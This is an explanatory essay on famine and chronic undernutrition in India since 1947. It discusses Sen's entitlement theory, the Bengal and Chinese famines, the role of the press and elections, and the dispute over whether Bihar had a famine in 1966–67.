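# Why India ended famine but not chronic undernutrition

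## Famine, chronic undernutrition and India since 1947

The Bengal famine of 1943 killed about 3 million people in a province of British India that is now divided between India and Bangladesh. India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947, but ordinary hunger has remained widespread. In 1998–99 the National Family Health Survey (NFHS), the country's main periodic household survey of health and nutrition, found that 47 per cent of young children were undernourished by weight for age, as the economist Jean Drèze (2004) reported in *Democracy and Right to Food*.

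A decade before that survey, Drèze and his fellow economist Amartya Sen had described this combination in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989). They wrote that public intervention in India had stopped several threatened famines, but that everyday hunger continued and was worst in the villages. Success at one task evidently does not bring success at the other. China reduced everyday hunger much further than India did, but between 1958 and 1961 it had a famine in which tens of millions of people died.

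### Two kinds of hunger

Drèze and Sen use "famine" to mean acute starvation with a sharp rise in deaths. It lasts for a limited time and usually affects a particular region. Chronic undernutrition is a lasting failure to get or absorb enough nourishment, without any sudden rise in deaths. A child with constant diarrhoea can eat reasonable meals and still be undernourished, so Drèze and Sen count clean water, sanitation, health care and schooling, as well as food, among the things that decide how well nourished people are.

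Demographers measure a famine by its excess mortality, the number of deaths above what they would expect from a baseline such as the years just before. The result depends on the baseline and on how long they count, since epidemics often outlast the hunger. For Bengal, the official inquiry estimated 1.5 million deaths, and Sen later calculated about twice as many.

A starvation death, unlike a famine, is a single death that someone attributes to lack of food. It can happen in a year of good harvests and in a district with no reported famine. This attribution can often be disputed, because people weakened by hunger tend to die of an infection, which a doctor or an official can truthfully record as the cause of death.

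The two kinds of hunger also call for different responses. Speed matters most in a famine, so Drèze and Sen favour whatever already works, such as handing out cash and letting private traders bring in the grain. Chronic undernutrition leaves time for slower measures such as building institutions, reforming the law or redistributing land.

### Entitlement

People can starve in a place that has enough food if they cannot obtain it, which Sen calls a failure of entitlement. A person's entitlement is the set of goods she can command by owning, growing, earning, trading or receiving them. It depends on what the law and the market allow her to obtain, regardless of what she deserves.

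A woman might work in other people's rice fields for a daily wage that buys three kilograms of rice. Her family eats two kilograms a day, and she spends the rest of the money on oil, salt and fuel. If the price of rice triples and her wage stays the same, a day's work buys only one kilogram. Even if she spends her whole wage on rice, her family has half the rice it needs, while the shop has as much in stock as before. She may have harvested some of that rice herself, but her contract gives her only a wage, and the crop belongs to the landowner.

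A labourer's endowment is what she owns at the start, in this case little more than her ability to work. Her exchange entitlement is what she can get in return for it. People can be ruined if their endowment shrinks, as when a peasant loses his land or falls ill, or if their exchange entitlement shrinks, as when jobs disappear, wages fall or food prices outpace them.

Something close to the labourer's case happened in Bengal. In *Poverty and Famines*, Sen (1981) compared daily wages from the log books of a farm and a dairy in Birbhum district with local rice prices. In December 1941 an unskilled man earned 0.37 rupees a day and a seer of rice, a little under a kilogram, cost 0.14 rupees, so a day's work bought about 2.6 seers. By May 1943 he earned 0.50 rupees but rice cost 0.78, so a day's work bought 0.64 seers, about a quarter of the earlier amount. In the last five of those months, the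 price of rice roughly tripled while the daily wage rose by 0.06 rupees. Village barbers fared even worse, and by the summer a haircut bought less than a fifth as much rice as it once had. Subsidised distribution kept food affordable in Calcutta, where residents saw the famine mainly as a stream of destitute people arriving from the countryside.

Sen also argued that Bengal had not run out of grain. He estimated that the supply of rice and wheat per head was about 9 per cent higher in 1943 than in 1941, a year without famine. The economist Mohiuddin Alamgir objected that some districts were much shorter of food than others and that supplies fell badly between April and October. Sen replied that grain left the countryside because buyers in Calcutta could pay more for it, which he saw as an entitlement failure rather than evidence of an overall shortage. His estimate is uncertain because nobody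 kept figures on how much old rice Bengal had in store at the start of 1943. Even if it is wrong, the collapse in what a wage could buy helps to explain why landless labourers starved while farmers with rice to sell did not.

The idea of entitlement also applies to everyday hunger. If the labourer's wage had bought only one and a half kilograms of rice in every ordinary year, there would have been no crisis to notice, but her children would have grown up short of food.

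### Stunting, wasting and underweight

Most evidence on chronic undernutrition comes from measuring small children. Surveyors compare each child's height and weight with those of a healthy reference population, and they use the same cut-off for all three of the standard measures: two standard deviations below the median. A standard deviation expresses how widely healthy children are spread around the middle. Some healthy children are simply small, so about 2.3 per cent of them fall below the line. The official report on the 2005–06 survey, *Nutrition in India* (2009) by Arnold, Parasuraman and colleagues, gave these shares for Indian children under five:

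| Measure | Comparison | What it detects | Share, 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stunting | Height for age | Poor nourishment over a long period, often made worse by repeated illness | 48% |
| Wasting | Weight for height | A recent failure to get enough nourishment, or a recent illness such as diarrhoea | 20% |
| Underweight | Weight for age | Either of these, or both | 43% |

A girl of 18 months who is 73 centimetres long and weighs 7.8 kilograms is both stunted and underweight by the standards of the World Health Organization (WHO). Its growth tables, *Length-for-age GIRLS* and *Weight-for-age GIRLS*, give medians of 80.7 centimetres and 10.2 kilograms for her age. The cut-off for stunting is just under 75 centimetres, and the cut-off for underweight is just over 8 kilograms. She is not wasted, because her weight is within the normal range for her length. She is as long as a typical girl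 of eleven months, and a stranger who did not know her age might see nothing wrong.

A second girl of 18 months also weighs 7.8 kilograms but is 80 centimetres long. She too is underweight, but she is wasted and not stunted. She grew normally until something, probably recent, made her lose weight. Both girls count the same in the underweight figure, so it is useful as a summary but of little use for working out what happened to either of them.

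Stunting is the best of the three measures for tracking chronic undernutrition. Arnold and colleagues explain that it hardly varies with the season, epidemics or temporary food shortages. A high rate therefore reflects years of poor nourishment rather than a single bad harvest.

Underweight rates from different years are hard to compare directly because the growth standard has changed. The 47 per cent for 1998–99 covers children under three and is based on an older, American growth reference. The same survey found 45.5 per cent stunted and 15.5 per cent wasted (Ghosh 2007, *National Family Health Survey*). In 2006 the WHO published new standards based on measurements of properly fed children in six countries, including India. By these standards, the underweight share for 1998–99 was 42.7 per cent, according to the Ministry of Women and Child Development's answer to parliament, *Nutrition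 Programmes for Children* (2008). The 2023–24 survey put it at 31.8 per cent, as reported in NDTV's *India has recorded progress in health, nutrition and social development*.

### What chronic undernutrition does

The gravest effect of undernutrition is on survival. Wasting strongly predicts death before the age of five, as Scroll.in reported, citing the WHO. Undernutrition and infection worsen each other, because a badly nourished child resists disease less well, and a sick child eats less and absorbs less of her food. Drèze calculated from the 1998–99 survey that at least half of Indian children under three had a fever, diarrhoea or a respiratory infection in any given fortnight. Children killed by this combination of undernutrition and infection die singly, of pneumonia or diarrhoea, at home or in a clinic.

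Drèze lists reduced learning ability and greater exposure to disease among the effects on those who survive. Some of the damage lasts into adult life. In the same survey, 36 per cent of adult women had a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) below 18.5, the usual sign of a chronic lack of food energy, and 52 per cent were anaemic. Thin and anaemic women are more likely to have small babies, so the deprivation passes to the next generation before birth. In the international figures Drèze used, only Bangladesh and Ethiopia had a larger share of babies with low birthweight than India.

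### The famine threats since independence

Independence did not end the droughts. Drèze and Sen name four occasions on which a severe famine threatened and, in their judgement, did not arrive:

- **Bihar, 1967.** After two bad years the state's grain output fell to about half its normal level. Whether Bihar really escaped famine is a matter of dispute.
- **Maharashtra, 1973.** Three years of drought brought cereal output down to 51 kilograms per person in 1972–73, less than a third of what the average Indian ate in a year. At the peak about 5 million people were at work on public relief projects.
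- **West Bengal, 1979.** Drought struck much of the country, and the government drew on large grain stocks to steady prices and pay for relief work.
- **Gujarat, 1987.** National grain output per head fell about 13 per cent below its recent average. Cereal prices rose by only 7 per cent, largely because the government sold more than half of the grain it held.

Plentiful food does not explain how India escaped famine after 1947. Harvests grew, but so did the population, and much of the extra grain replaced imports or went into government stores. When Drèze and Sen wrote, grain consumption per head had stayed nearly constant for forty years. The rural poor were also still too poor to withstand the loss of a season's income.

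India ended famine mainly through relief, using a method that dates from British rule. In 1880 a Famine Commission recommended that each region have a Famine Code, a manual for local officials on recognising and dealing with a famine. Officials were to offer hard manual labour at a subsistence wage to those who could work, and free relief to those who could not. The labour served as a test of need, because no administration could investigate millions of applicants, and the commission reckoned that only people in real want would do such work for so little. In the terms used above, the wage replaces the entitlement that the drought has destroyed, and traders then have a reason to send grain to the district. Free relief for people unable to work can also reach the right households. When Drèze looked at the 26 beneficiaries in three Gujarat villages during the 1987 drought, he found only one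 doubtful case.

After independence, governments began buying and selling grain on a large scale to hold prices down, which the British had refused on principle to do. This strengthened the relief system, but having such a system cannot be the whole reason famine ended, because Bengal had a Famine Code in 1943. The authorities deliberately ignored it and never declared a famine. Drèze and Sen think this decision may account for a large part of the deaths.

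*The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* recounts how Indian nationalists turned the disaster into a political claim. Four years after the famine, India had its own government, which had to win elections and faced opposition parties and newspapers that could attack it for letting people starve. India still had elections and much the same newspapers in the 1990s, when about half of its small children were underweight. Why did governments open relief works within months of a failed harvest, but do so little over decades about everyday hunger?

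## Drèze and Sen's view that famine makes news and everyday hunger does not

Drèze and Sen argue that famine quickly becomes a public scandal in India, while everyday hunger hardly ever does. Reporters write about people who are starving, opposition politicians take up the reports, and ministers who want to stay in office open relief works. Sen set out an early version of this argument in The New York Review of Books in December 1982. He wrote that India's political system permits hunger as long as it is quiet and not acute, but does not permit famine, which is too acute and cannot happen quietly.

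### The relief procedure and the political trigger

Drèze and Sen divide India's protection against famine into a relief procedure and a political "triggering mechanism". The procedure, which dates back to the Famine Codes, provides paid public works and direct help for those who cannot work. The trigger is democratic pressure on the government from elections, opposition parties and the press, which makes ministers start the procedure in time and keep it ready between droughts.

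Drèze (1988) describes in *Famine Prevention in India* how the procedure came out of decades of failure. Baird Smith, who reported on the famine of 1860–61, called India's famines "rather famines of work than of food", since labourers lost their wages while merchants still had grain to sell. Relief tended to begin late, after people had left their villages and started to die along the roads. Officials then surveyed the district and opened a works site, where they had to organise half-starved crowds. If they paid too little, people deserted and died, but if they paid more, labourers left their ordinary jobs to join. The government did prevent the worst in Bihar in 1873–74, but the Famine Commission of 1880 remarked with regret that "life was preserved, but money was spent profusely".

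The commission proposed writing the rules in advance, so that an official with a Famine Code would not have to devise a plan during a disaster. He would not usually have to move grain himself either, because merchants had railways and the telegraph by 1880, and the commission expected them to supply any district where people had money to spend. Around 1860, by contrast, grain might cost four rupees a maund (about 37 kilograms) in one bazaar and one and a half rupees in another less than thirty miles away, because no road joined them.

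The Codes seem to have helped even without an elected government. In Drèze's chronology, famines were frequent and severe before 1880 and rare from then until the Bengal famine of 1943, apart from two very large ones in 1896–97 and 1899–1900. This is a problem for any theory that credits elections alone, since British officials evidently had their own reasons to act. Drèze finds those reasons obscure, but suggests fear of unrest, concern for tax revenue, opinion in Britain and real compassion. He calls the Codes an essential but "not quite decisive" step.

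Nothing forced the government to apply the Famine Codes, as became clear in 1943. The Governor of Bengal, Sir T. Rutherford, told the Viceroy that the government had not declared a famine because a declaration would have obliged it to provide the relief set out in the Codes.

An elected minister might also want to avoid that obligation, but Drèze and Sen claim that he could not get away with it, because journalists and opposition politicians would find the starving people and ask why no relief works had opened. Consistent with this, Indian state governments gave more generous disaster relief between 1958 and 1992 where newspaper circulation was higher and electoral accountability stronger. Drèze counts the relief works in Maharashtra during the 1970–73 drought among the most successful, but warns that they were not typical.

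### China's famine of 1958–61

China had an extensive food distribution system when its harvests began to fail, yet it suffered what may be the deadliest famine on record. Drèze and Sen cite estimates of 16.5 million to 29.5 million deaths. They argue that China could already deliver relief but that nothing prompted the government to do so.

The famine followed the Great Leap Forward, a campaign begun in late 1957 in which the Communist Party tried to transform the economy within a few years. Bad weather contributed to the collapse of farming, but Drèze and Sen put most of the blame on the campaign. Grain output per head averaged 308 kilograms in 1956 and 1957, then fell to 17 per cent below that average in 1959 and 30 per cent below it in 1960.

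Meanwhile local leaders exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and then were afraid to admit that anything had gone wrong. In 1959–60 the national leadership believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did, according to the China scholar Thomas Bernstein, whom Drèze and Sen quote.

Acting on these reports, the state took more grain from the villages. Its net procurement rose from 15–17 per cent of the harvest in the two years before the famine to 21 per cent in 1958 and 28 per cent in 1959. The grain left in the countryside, averaged over the whole population, fell from about 259 kilograms per head before the famine to about 184 kilograms in 1959. This was a fall of 29 per cent, while the harvest fell by 17 per cent.

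China also kept exporting grain. Its net cereal exports rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 1957 to 4.2 million in 1959, and were still 2.7 million in 1960. Villagers in Yunnan, one of the better supplied provinces, had 209 kilograms of grain each in 1960. At that rate, the 1959 exports would have fed 20 million people for a year. Imports had almost stopped, and recovered only in 1961, when the leadership recognised the disaster and bought 5.8 million tonnes.

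For three years no Chinese leader publicly admitted there was a famine. Ordinary people did not know how far it reached, and foreigners knew even less. Hunger was also very uneven. In 1960 townspeople in Hebei province had 288 kilograms of grain per person, while villagers had 122. That year's poor harvest came to about 216 kilograms per person across China, before setting aside seed and fodder. Drèze and Sen therefore think the country could have shared the shortage in a bearable way.

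India's newspapers and opposition parties have never faced a harvest collapse as large as China's in 1960. The drought of 1987 reduced India's national harvest by much less. Cash relief works because traders can bring in grain from elsewhere, and in 1960 grain was much scarcer throughout China. A free press might have done more good earlier, by making it harder to continue the Great Leap, but that would have meant preventing a bad policy, not prompting relief after the harvest had failed.

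### Information and pressure

Journalists can help in a famine by telling a government what it does not know, and by making it politically risky for ministers to ignore what they do know. China lacked both kinds of help. In 1962 Mao Zedong conceded the loss of information, saying that without democracy leaders cannot understand what is happening below them. In the passage Drèze and Sen quote, he was concerned with better planning and did not consider whether leaders might act sooner if they could lose office.

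The Bengal government knew about the famine, since Rutherford could hardly have explained why it had not declared one otherwise. But wartime censorship restrained the newspapers, and voters could not remove him. Sen had pressure from the press and voters in mind when he wrote in a 1982 essay that even a fraction of China's death toll would have caused a storm in the Indian press and parliament. He thought the government would almost certainly have had to resign.

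In this respect, everyday hunger is more like the Bengal famine than the Chinese one. India's government has had good figures on it for decades. Drèze notes that the first round of the government's own health survey, in 1992–93, found 53 per cent of small children underweight. Officials did not need the press to inform them of the problem, but if Drèze and Sen are right, they have lacked the pressure to act on it.

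### Why everyday hunger is not news

Drèze and Sen argue that starvation deaths and extreme deprivation are newsworthy, whereas everyday hunger, which they call endemic hunger, is "primarily a statistical picture". It raises rates of illness and death, which people cannot see directly. They add that endemic hunger is inherently harder to make a focus of political conflict, and that doing so had been largely beyond the normal activities of Indian journalists and politicians.

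In an article for people who want more coverage of hunger, Guha Thakurta and Chaturvedi (*Food and Nutrition Justice*) list five things that editors look for in a story: timeliness, prominence, closeness to the reader, consequence and human interest. Everyday hunger has enormous consequences, but it is never timely. If 47 per cent of small children are underweight this year, the share was probably much the same last month, and an editor can hold the story until tomorrow. A death from starvation, by contrast, happens to a named person in a particular village on a particular date, and a reporter can telephone an official about it.

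Everyday hunger can also make the news when it takes a strange form. In April 2010 newspapers reported that people in a village in Uttar Pradesh, including children, were eating mud to survive. There was a public outcry, and the state government acted quickly. The families had presumably been poor for a long time before these reports.

A hunger statistic can make headlines when it is presented as a contest between countries. In October 2010 the Press Trust of India, the country's largest news agency, reported a new Global Hunger Index in which India ranked 67th of 84 countries. The agency's reporter led with the rankings of China, which was ninth, and Pakistan, which was 52nd. Guha Thakurta and Chaturvedi credit that comparison for the wide coverage. But a national ranking does not single out a particular minister or district, and it is hard to think of a relief work that anyone could have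 opened immediately in response.

Guha Thakurta and Chaturvedi quote the journalist P. Sainath, who wrote about rural India for *The Hindu*, as warning that focusing only on starvation deaths seems to imply that all is well as long as people do not die. On this view, the coverage that protects India from famine may make everyday hunger look more acceptable.

Sen has also given a more political explanation. In *The glory and the blemishes of the Indian news media* (2012), he praised India's free press but criticised a bias in what it chose to cover, which he connected with class divisions. Thirty years earlier, he had made a related point about an Indian elite of millions of civil servants, teachers, business people, office workers and landowners. He wrote that their conscience would not tolerate a famine, but that they gave no high priority to quiet hunger. Guha Thakurta and Chaturvedi add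 the commercial reason that advertisers have little interest in hungry people.

Drèze and Sen hold both explanations, but the two have different implications. If newspapers neglect hunger because it is slow and statistical, they should neglect any slow harm, whoever the victims are, whereas if they neglect it because the victims are poor, they should give plenty of space to slow harms that affect their readers. In a small study summarised by Guha Thakurta and Chaturvedi, the media scholar Ammu Joseph went through six English-language dailies published in Bangalore over ten days in January 2006. The papers mentioned food most often in restaurant reviews, recipes and reports of food festivals, but they also carried advice on healthy diets and research findings about chocolate and the heart. They covered these subjects even though heart disease is also slow and editors know the effects of chocolate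 only through statistics, so the identity of the readers must explain a good part of the neglect of hunger. This points towards Drèze's more general argument that poor people are shut out of Indian politics.

Kerala and Sri Lanka suggest that everyday hunger can attract enough attention in a democracy. Sri Lanka had elections and an income per head similar to India's in 1982, but Sen reported that endemic hunger was much rarer there and that people lived about 66 years on average, compared with 52 in India. Its food subsidies had cost no more than 5 per cent of national income. Kerala, a southern Indian state with the same national institutions as the rest of the country, had a life expectancy much closer to Sri Lanka's than to India's. Sen links Kerala's success to long-established schooling and the elite's weaker hold. Drèze and Sen do not regard the neglect of everyday hunger as inevitable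 either, and wrote in 1989 that there were already some signs of change.

Drèze and Sen attribute China's progress against everyday hunger to the ruling party's own commitment, which produced rationing, village clinics and "barefoot doctors" with basic training. In 1981 China had one doctor for every 1,730 people and India had one for every 3,700. Life expectancy in China rose from the low 40s to the high 60s, although annual grain output per person was nearly the same in 1975–77 (305 kilograms) as in 1955–57 (301).

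A ruling party can also lose interest in health care. In 1977 about 90 per cent of China's rural production brigades ran a cooperative health insurance scheme, but by 1985, after the economic reforms, only about 34 per cent did. The demographer Judith Banister estimated that life expectancy fell from 65.1 to 64.6 years between 1978 and 1984, while incomes were growing fast. The Chinese death statistics are doubtful and the fall is small, but the long improvement in life expectancy had at least stopped. Villagers who lost their insurance had no opposition party to take up their case.

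### How much newspapers print about hunger

In 1989, Drèze and Sen cited Sen's earlier essays and the work of the journalist Narasimhan Ram for their view of the press, but gave no count of newspaper stories. Ram also wrote the chapter *An Independent Press and Anti-hunger Strategies* in UNU-WIDER's *The Political Economy of Hunger*, a collection that Drèze and Sen helped edit.

Drèze later gave figures for the editorial page of *The Hindu*, which he considers one of India's finest English-language newspapers. The page then carried two opinion articles a day. Of 300 published from January to June 2000, about 30 dealt with social questions of any kind, including education, poverty, gender and human rights, and none dealt with health or nutrition.

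This is striking, but it covers only one newspaper over six months. If, over a longer period, 1% of the paper's opinion articles had been about nutrition, a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time, so the true share could have been as high as 1%. *The Hindu* also employed Sainath to write about the countryside, and a count of opinion articles would not include his reports. Most undernourished Indians, and most of the politicians who wanted their votes, would have read or heard the news in languages other than English.

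The news reports Joseph picked out from her ten days in Bangalore concerned extreme acts. A mother in Bihar had killed herself and her small son after months without enough food, and farmers in Maharashtra had set up a "kidney sale centre" to publicise their debts. Everyday hunger appeared in comment articles, one about a village grain bank and one that mentioned school meals in passing. Drèze and Sen's theory predicts roughly this division, although a few examples from six papers prove little.

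In 2003 Drèze said that coverage of hunger had grown considerably over the previous couple of years and had shifted usefully from starvation deaths towards chronic hunger. He partly credited the right-to-food campaign. His count comes from just before this increase, so it may reflect a low point.

Ten years later he and Sen were still dissatisfied. In *An Uncertain Glory* (2013) they held the media partly responsible for a serious imbalance in India's public debate, according to a summary by IDE-JETRO, a Japanese institute that studies developing economies. The institute's commentator added that Indian media, particularly business papers, often present anti-poverty programmes as nothing but waste. In *Why is there so much hunger in the world?* (2013), Sen told a United Nations audience that Indians read more newspapers than any other nation, but that news and editorial coverage of endemic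 hunger had been "oddly limited".

Neither Drèze nor Sen gave a new count to support this. Welch (2014), in *Untouchable Hunger*, studied the English-language press from May 2012 to April 2014, but her subject was how newspapers portrayed child poverty and hunger. The claim that everyday hunger gets little coverage is plausible, and Drèze and Sen know the Indian press well, but the numbers supporting the claim are few and old.

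### Comparing ordinary deaths with famine deaths

Drèze and Sen end their comparison of India and China with a calculation about the deaths that do not make news. India's crude death rate, the number of deaths a year per thousand people, was 12, and China's was 7. They multiply the difference of 5 per thousand by India's 1986 population of 781 million and get 3.9 million extra deaths a year. By the highest estimate, 29.5 million people died in the Chinese famine. India would have that many extra deaths in about seven and a half years, which they round to eight. With a lower estimate of 23 million, it would take six.

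The result depends on the death rate used for China. Banister corrected the official statistics for missing deaths and estimated a rate of 8.0 per thousand for 1984. With her figure, the difference between the two countries is 4 per thousand, which means 3.1 million extra deaths a year in India. At that rate, the extra deaths take more than nine years to match the famine's toll.

The two numbers also measure different things. Demographers estimate the Chinese famine's toll by comparing deaths during it with China's own death rate just before. Drèze and Sen instead compare India's death rate with that of China, which had done unusually well for its income. Their figure estimates how many lives India would save each year if it matched China's death rate. That is a reasonable thing to estimate, but it is not excess mortality in the sense used for famines.

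Hunger did not cause all of these deaths either. Drèze and Sen write of "regular deprivation", which covers bad water, missing clinics and poor schooling as well as lack of food. In a 2012 report quoted by Guha Thakurta and Chaturvedi, the charity Save the Children attributed more than a third of child deaths worldwide to malnutrition. As a rough estimate, if malnutrition also caused a third of India's 3.9 million extra deaths a year, it would kill 1.3 million people a year, and India would need about 23 years to equal the death toll of the Chinese famine. The share for people of all ages may be quite different.

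The most serious weakness is that a crude death rate depends on the population's age. Suppose that in each of two countries, 3 in every thousand people under 60 and 40 in every thousand people over 60 die each year. If 10 per cent of people in the first country are over 60, its crude death rate is 6.7 per thousand. If 23 per cent of people in the second are over 60, its rate is 11.5, and it looks far less healthy even though the risk of death in each age group is the same.

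In the 1980s this probably did not distort the comparison much. China's birth rate had fallen further, so it had relatively fewer infants, who die at high rates in poor countries, and relatively more old people, who die at high rates everywhere. These differences have opposite effects on the overall death rate. China was also well ahead in life expectancy, which does not depend on age structure. Banister's cautious estimate for China was about 65 years, when India's life expectancy was in the mid-50s.

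The same calculation gives an absurd answer today. India's crude death rate was 6.4 per 1,000 people in 2024, according to Sanskriti IAS's *Sample Registration System SRS Statistical Report 2024 released*, a summary of the official survey. China's was higher, at 8.04 in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China on the 2025 National* (2026). India registered 8.94 million deaths in 2024, or 99.4 per cent of all deaths, according to Shankar IAS Parliament's *Latest Civil Registration Data of India*. At a rate of 6.4, that implies a population of about 1.4 billion.

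| Rates used | India | China | India's population | Extra deaths in India per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drèze and Sen's, for 1986 | 12 | 7 | 781 million | 3.9 million |
| The same, with Banister's rate for China in 1984 | 12 | 8.0 | 781 million | 3.1 million |
| Latest official rates | 6.4 | 8.04 | about 1.4 billion | minus 2.3 million |

The last line is negative because India would have 2.3 million more deaths a year at China's death rate, which is higher because China's population is older. In China 23.0 per cent of people are now 60 or older, more than twice the share in India. India's death rate has also roughly halved since 1986, which is a real improvement, although part of the fall comes from families having fewer babies.

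Crude death rates are much better for detecting a sudden disaster within one country, because the age structure hardly changes from one year to the next. India's rate rose from 6.0 in 2020 to 7.5 in 2021, the worst year of the Covid-19 pandemic, and population ageing could not have caused that increase.

Ordinary deaths are better compared among people of the same age. Sanskriti IAS reports that 24 of every thousand babies born in India in 2024 died before their first birthday, compared with 8 in Kerala. India registered about 25.5 million births that year, so roughly 410,000 fewer infants would have died if the whole country had matched Kerala. That is far below 3.9 million, but it covers only the first year of life and compares India with one of its own states, which has the same constitution and national newspapers. These deaths come to about 1,100 a day, scattered over thousands of villages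 and towns, from causes such as premature birth, pneumonia and diarrhoea.

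## The objection that famine and starvation deaths did not end in 1947

Several scholars doubt that India ended famine. They usually cite Bihar in 1966–67, which Drèze and Sen count as a famine that was averted. Others point to the starvation deaths that newspapers have reported year after year from a few poor districts.

### Bihar in 1966–67

Bihar had about 52 million people in 1967 and very little irrigation. The drought roughly halved its grain output, but hit some districts much harder than others. Gaya district produced 20 per cent of its usual grain and Patna 22 per cent, while Saran, in the north, produced 75 per cent. Drèze calculates that even after massive imports, the grain available per person was about 30 per cent below ordinary levels.

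Government policy probably made the shortage worse. A system called zoning barred private traders from carrying grain between zones of the country. It was meant to help officials buy up grain in surplus areas, but it also stopped merchants from bringing grain to places where prices were high, which the Famine Codes relied on them to do. In August 1967, a quintal of rice (100 kilograms) cost 288 rupees in Bihar and less than 90 in Punjab, according to Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*.

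State surveyors found that average intake in several parts of south Bihar had fallen from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200. In May 1967 a team from the Nutrition Research Laboratories in Hyderabad visited seven villages. In the worst-hit villages, labourers ate 1,210 calories a day and cultivators 1,840. In the least affected, labourers ate 2,280 and cultivators 2,660. The team surveyed only about 130 households, but doctors from the All-India Institute of Medical Sciences also found widespread malnutrition, including famine oedema, the swelling that comes with starvation. Of the 49 oedema patients they selected for close study, only four owned any land, and five died in hospital.

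Bihar's government declared a famine on 20 April 1967. Under its own rules it should have done so once more than 1 per cent of the population had been on the dole for two months, prices were high and large numbers were turning up at relief works. Drèze thinks Bihar met these conditions by late February, if not before. He attributes the delay entirely to politics, in particular that month's general election. The declaration came only two months before the monsoon, which makes relief very hard to organise. When surveyors asked people which months had been hard, most named November, December and January, before large-scale relief began.

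The relief also departed from the Famine Codes by making little use of public works, which employed an average of about 440,000 people between January and June 1967. As a share of the population, attendance at public works in Maharashtra in the same months of 1973 was nearly eight times as high. Bihar relied more on free school meals from the charity CARE and the United Nations children's agency UNICEF. These meals reached 373,000 people a day in January and 4.3 million in May.

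Many foreign commentators nevertheless praised Bihar as a triumph. Drèze accepts that mass starvation would have followed without relief, but he calls the relief a success only in a trivial sense. He also points out that two influential accounts came from people with a personal interest in how the events were portrayed, one a former chief official of Palamau, among the worst-hit districts, and the other a former information adviser to the prime minister.

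Myhrvold-Hanssen goes further and argues that Bihar had a famine by Sen's own criteria. Sen associates famine chiefly with a sudden collapse in food consumption, rather than a low level or a gradual decline, and expects it to hurt some groups much more than others. Food consumption in Bihar did collapse suddenly, and the gap between groups widened with scarcity. Labourers ate 14 per cent fewer calories than cultivators in the least affected villages and 34 per cent fewer in the worst affected. Deaths also seem to have risen, as the registered death rate in 1967 was 13.9 per thousand, 34 per cent higher than in 1968. India had elections, opposition parties and a free press throughout, so Myhrvold-Hanssen concludes that these are not enough to prevent famine.

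Myhrvold-Hanssen cites the political scientist Paul Brass, who found that journalists turned the crisis into a political drama in which many politicians knowingly played their parts. But in Brass's account, Bihar's newspapers did not see through the official explanation, which blamed everything on the drought.

### How many people died

The figure of 34 per cent depends heavily on using 1968 as the baseline. Measured against 1966, when the registered death rate was 11.4 per thousand, the increase is only 22 per cent. Neither baseline is ideal, because people were already going hungry in late 1966, and deaths in 1968 may have been unusually low because some of the frailest people had died the year before.

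The data are also very poor. Tim Dyson, in *Demographic Responses to Famines in South Asia*, calls Bihar's registered death rates "virtually useless" because of abrupt changes in the population figures used to calculate them. The published rate jumped from 4.9 per thousand in 1964 to 16.0 in 1965, when officials cut the population figure from 48.6 million to 17.8 million. By these figures, the death rate was higher in 1965 than in 1967.

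Infant mortality is a better guide because statisticians calculate it from registered births, without needing to know the total population. Dyson, a demographer, finds no real increase in infant mortality for Bihar as a whole in 1966 or 1967. He concludes that there is little evidence of major excess mortality, although the data are too weak to rule it out.

*Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) reaches a higher figure because it accepts the registered death rates. It puts excess mortality at 1 per thousand in 1966 and 3.5 per thousand in 1967, or about 50,000 and 175,000 deaths in a population of roughly 50 million.

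The evidence of excess deaths is much stronger for Maharashtra in 1972–73, even though Drèze considers it the real success story and thinks mortality rose little, if at all. Dyson and Arup Maharatna compared registered deaths with the trend of earlier years and estimated about 130,000 excess deaths. A simpler comparison of 1973 with the years on either side gives about 70,000. Maharashtra did not necessarily do worse than Bihar, however. Its officials registered around four-fifths of deaths, while Bihar's registered only about a quarter, so a similar rise in Bihar could easily have gone unnoticed.

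Most of the excess deaths in Maharashtra came between July and November 1973, after the rains had returned. Dyson found the same pattern in the Indian famines of the late nineteenth century. Drought suppresses malaria, so death rates can stay low for months while people go hungry. When the rains return, disease spreads among people weakened by hunger. A reporter who visits at the height of the drought may therefore see few deaths, and most people die after the press has stopped covering the drought.

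The two states also differed in where people died. In Bihar, mortality rose most in the districts with the worst harvests, which fits Drèze's complaint that relief did not go where people needed it. In Maharashtra, it rose most in districts with relatively good harvests, perhaps because relief protected the worst-hit areas or because hungry people left them and died elsewhere.

Dyson also lowered the estimate for Bengal in 1943. Sen had used data for West Bengal only. When Dyson and Maharatna applied Sen's method to records for the whole province, they obtained 1.8 to 1.9 million excess deaths, and a slightly more sophisticated calculation gave 2.1 million. Even with this lower figure, Bengal's losses were far greater than those of Bihar or Maharashtra:

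| Crisis | Population | Estimates of excess deaths | Deaths per thousand people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal, 1943–44 | about 60 million | 2.1 million (Dyson) to 3 million (Sen) | 35 to 50 |
| Bihar, 1966–67 | about 50 million | little evidence of any (Dyson) to 225,000 over two years (Plümper and Neumayer) | up to 4.5 |
| Maharashtra, 1972–73 | about 50 million | few or none (Drèze) to 130,000 (Dyson) | up to 2.6 |

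### What counts as a famine

Part of the disagreement is about how to define famine. In one of his later books, Sen described it as "a sudden eruption of severe deprivation for a considerable section of the population". Bihar easily fits this description, which does not mention deaths. In 1989, Drèze and Sen also required a sharp rise in deaths, and the evidence for one in Bihar is uncertain.

Hunger and mortality do not always rise together. In 1905–06 crops failed on more than half the sown land in parts of Bombay Presidency, a province of British India. The death rate fell to between 32 and 35 per thousand, from an average of over 40 in the preceding years. Dyson still calls this a famine. He suggests that the dry weather reduced plague, and cites Maharatna's view that prompt relief saved many lives.

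Under the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, which governments and United Nations agencies now use to assess food crises, a famine requires at least two deaths a day for every 10,000 people, together with extreme food shortage and widespread acute malnutrition among children. Bihar's registered death rate of 13.9 per thousand in 1967 equals 0.38 deaths a day per 10,000 people, less than a fifth of that threshold. Registrars missed many deaths, and the true rate in a normal year was probably about 21 per thousand. Even if that rose by a third, it would be only 0.77 deaths a day per 10,000 people.

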